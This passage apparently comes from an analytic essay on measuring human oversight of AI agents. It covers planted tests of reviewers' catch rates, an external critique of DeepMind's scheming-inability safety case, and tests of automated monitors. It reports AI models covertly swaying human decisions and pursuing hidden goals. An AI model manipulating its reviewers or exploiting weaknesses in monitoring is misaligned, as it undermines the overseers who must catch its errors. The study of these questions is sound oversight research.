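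Test results may also overstate how well reviewers perform if they suspect they are being tested. People who write test cases tend to make the danger clear, if only so that everyone can agree on the right answer. PocketOS's deletion command would have been a harder test than most because its target was unlabelled.

Companies can reduce the problem by basing tests on accidents elsewhere and by asking outsiders to write some of the cases. They can also compare how often a reviewer catches planted dangers and real ones. Suppose Clara catches 70 per cent of the planted disasters but stopped only two of ten real dangerous proposals, and colleagues discovered the other eight after she had approved them. If her true catch rate were 70 per cent, she would do this badly only about once in 600 times. The company should conclude that its tests are too easy, especially since she may have missed other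 dangers that nobody has discovered.

### Whether anything could refute the argument

A more basic criticism of the case for rare vetoes is that it predicts nothing, because its defenders can count any outcome as support. If nothing goes wrong for ten years, the defenders can credit the reviewer, who was ready to stop a disaster. If a disaster does happen, they can say it proves how heavy the tail is and how much the company needs better review.

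The complaint is fair when the only evidence is a record without disasters. If the company knew that the agent made a disastrous proposal once a year on average, five years without a disaster would be about 55 times as likely with a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of such proposals as with one who catches none. But the company doesn't know the rate. If such proposals come once in a thousand years, five years without a disaster are almost certain with either reviewer, and the company can't tell from the record whether the reviewer is good or the agent is safe.

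Planted tests can show whether a reviewer who seldom rejects anything would catch a disaster, because the company knows that the danger was there. In the running example, a reviewer who makes 2,000 false rejections and can stop only the worst proposal breaks even at a catch rate of 5.5 per cent. If this reviewer approves 55 planted disasters in a row, the catch rate is below that break-even rate with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. Showing that a reviewer is excellent takes far more tests than this.

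Defenders could still save the argument by assuming a larger disaster. With a 2 per cent catch rate, the same reviewer would be worth paying if the worst loss were more than 27.5 million dollars. The company should therefore write down its loss estimates before the test, and anyone who wants to raise them afterwards should have to explain what could cause the larger loss.

Near misses that come to light after approval also count against a reviewer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record each defect in an AI system's work, how severe it was, and whether someone found it during review, after review but before the work went into use, or later. If most severe defects turn up after review, the review isn't working, even if none of them caused harm.

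The most direct evidence against the argument would be equal losses with and without review. A company could randomly assign tasks to be done with or without review and compare ordinary losses within months. Disasters are much harder to compare, because to detect an 80 per cent reduction in an event that happens once in 100,000 proposals, the company would need roughly a million proposals in each group and would have to let about 13 disasters happen. Equal ordinary losses would therefore undermine the claim that reviewers save money through everyday corrections, but would be little evidence of whether they prevent disasters.

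### How organisations assess oversight now

Most current methods examine how an organisation arranges its oversight, and few measure what the reviewers catch. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who watches a system, what information and authority each overseer has, and how each can step in. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

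Such a description can show that a reviewer has no real chance of success, perhaps because the prompt omits what the reviewer needs to know, but it can't show how often a well-equipped reviewer succeeds. Gaube and colleagues say researchers still need to develop ways to evaluate this. They warn that oversight without such evaluation can create an illusion of control and make the reviewer a scapegoat when something goes wrong.

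They also distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to perform better than either the person or the AI would alone. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people working with AI fell short of the last standard on average, but a rare veto can be worth having even if that standard isn't met.

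A safety case is a more formal kind of assessment, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Part of the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to cause it.

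In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that the quality of human oversight was "asserted, not demonstrated". The safety case didn't specify who would review the model's work, what they could refuse or how quickly they could act. DeepMind's own tests had found that models could sway people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

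Barrett and colleagues gave examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. These cases show that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, but they don't show how often oversight fails.

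Six people did the review, each working about one day a week for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to release a model or had written it as research. Their objection matters most if the company used it for a release decision, because that decision would have depended on a catch rate that nobody had measured.

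Planted tests could supply some of the missing evidence, but not enough for the strictest standards. Barrett and colleagues say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion tests without a failure.

AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way. Apollo Research has planted failures in agents' work to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were outsiders, so their results don't show how well those reviewers perform.

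Pistillo and colleagues would also test the senior staff who approve the most consequential decisions, such as model releases, by giving them deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents. They cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. But a company makes few such decisions, so it can run few of these tests. If its leaders rejected all of 12 flawed proposals in a year, their true miss rate could still be as high as 22 per cent.
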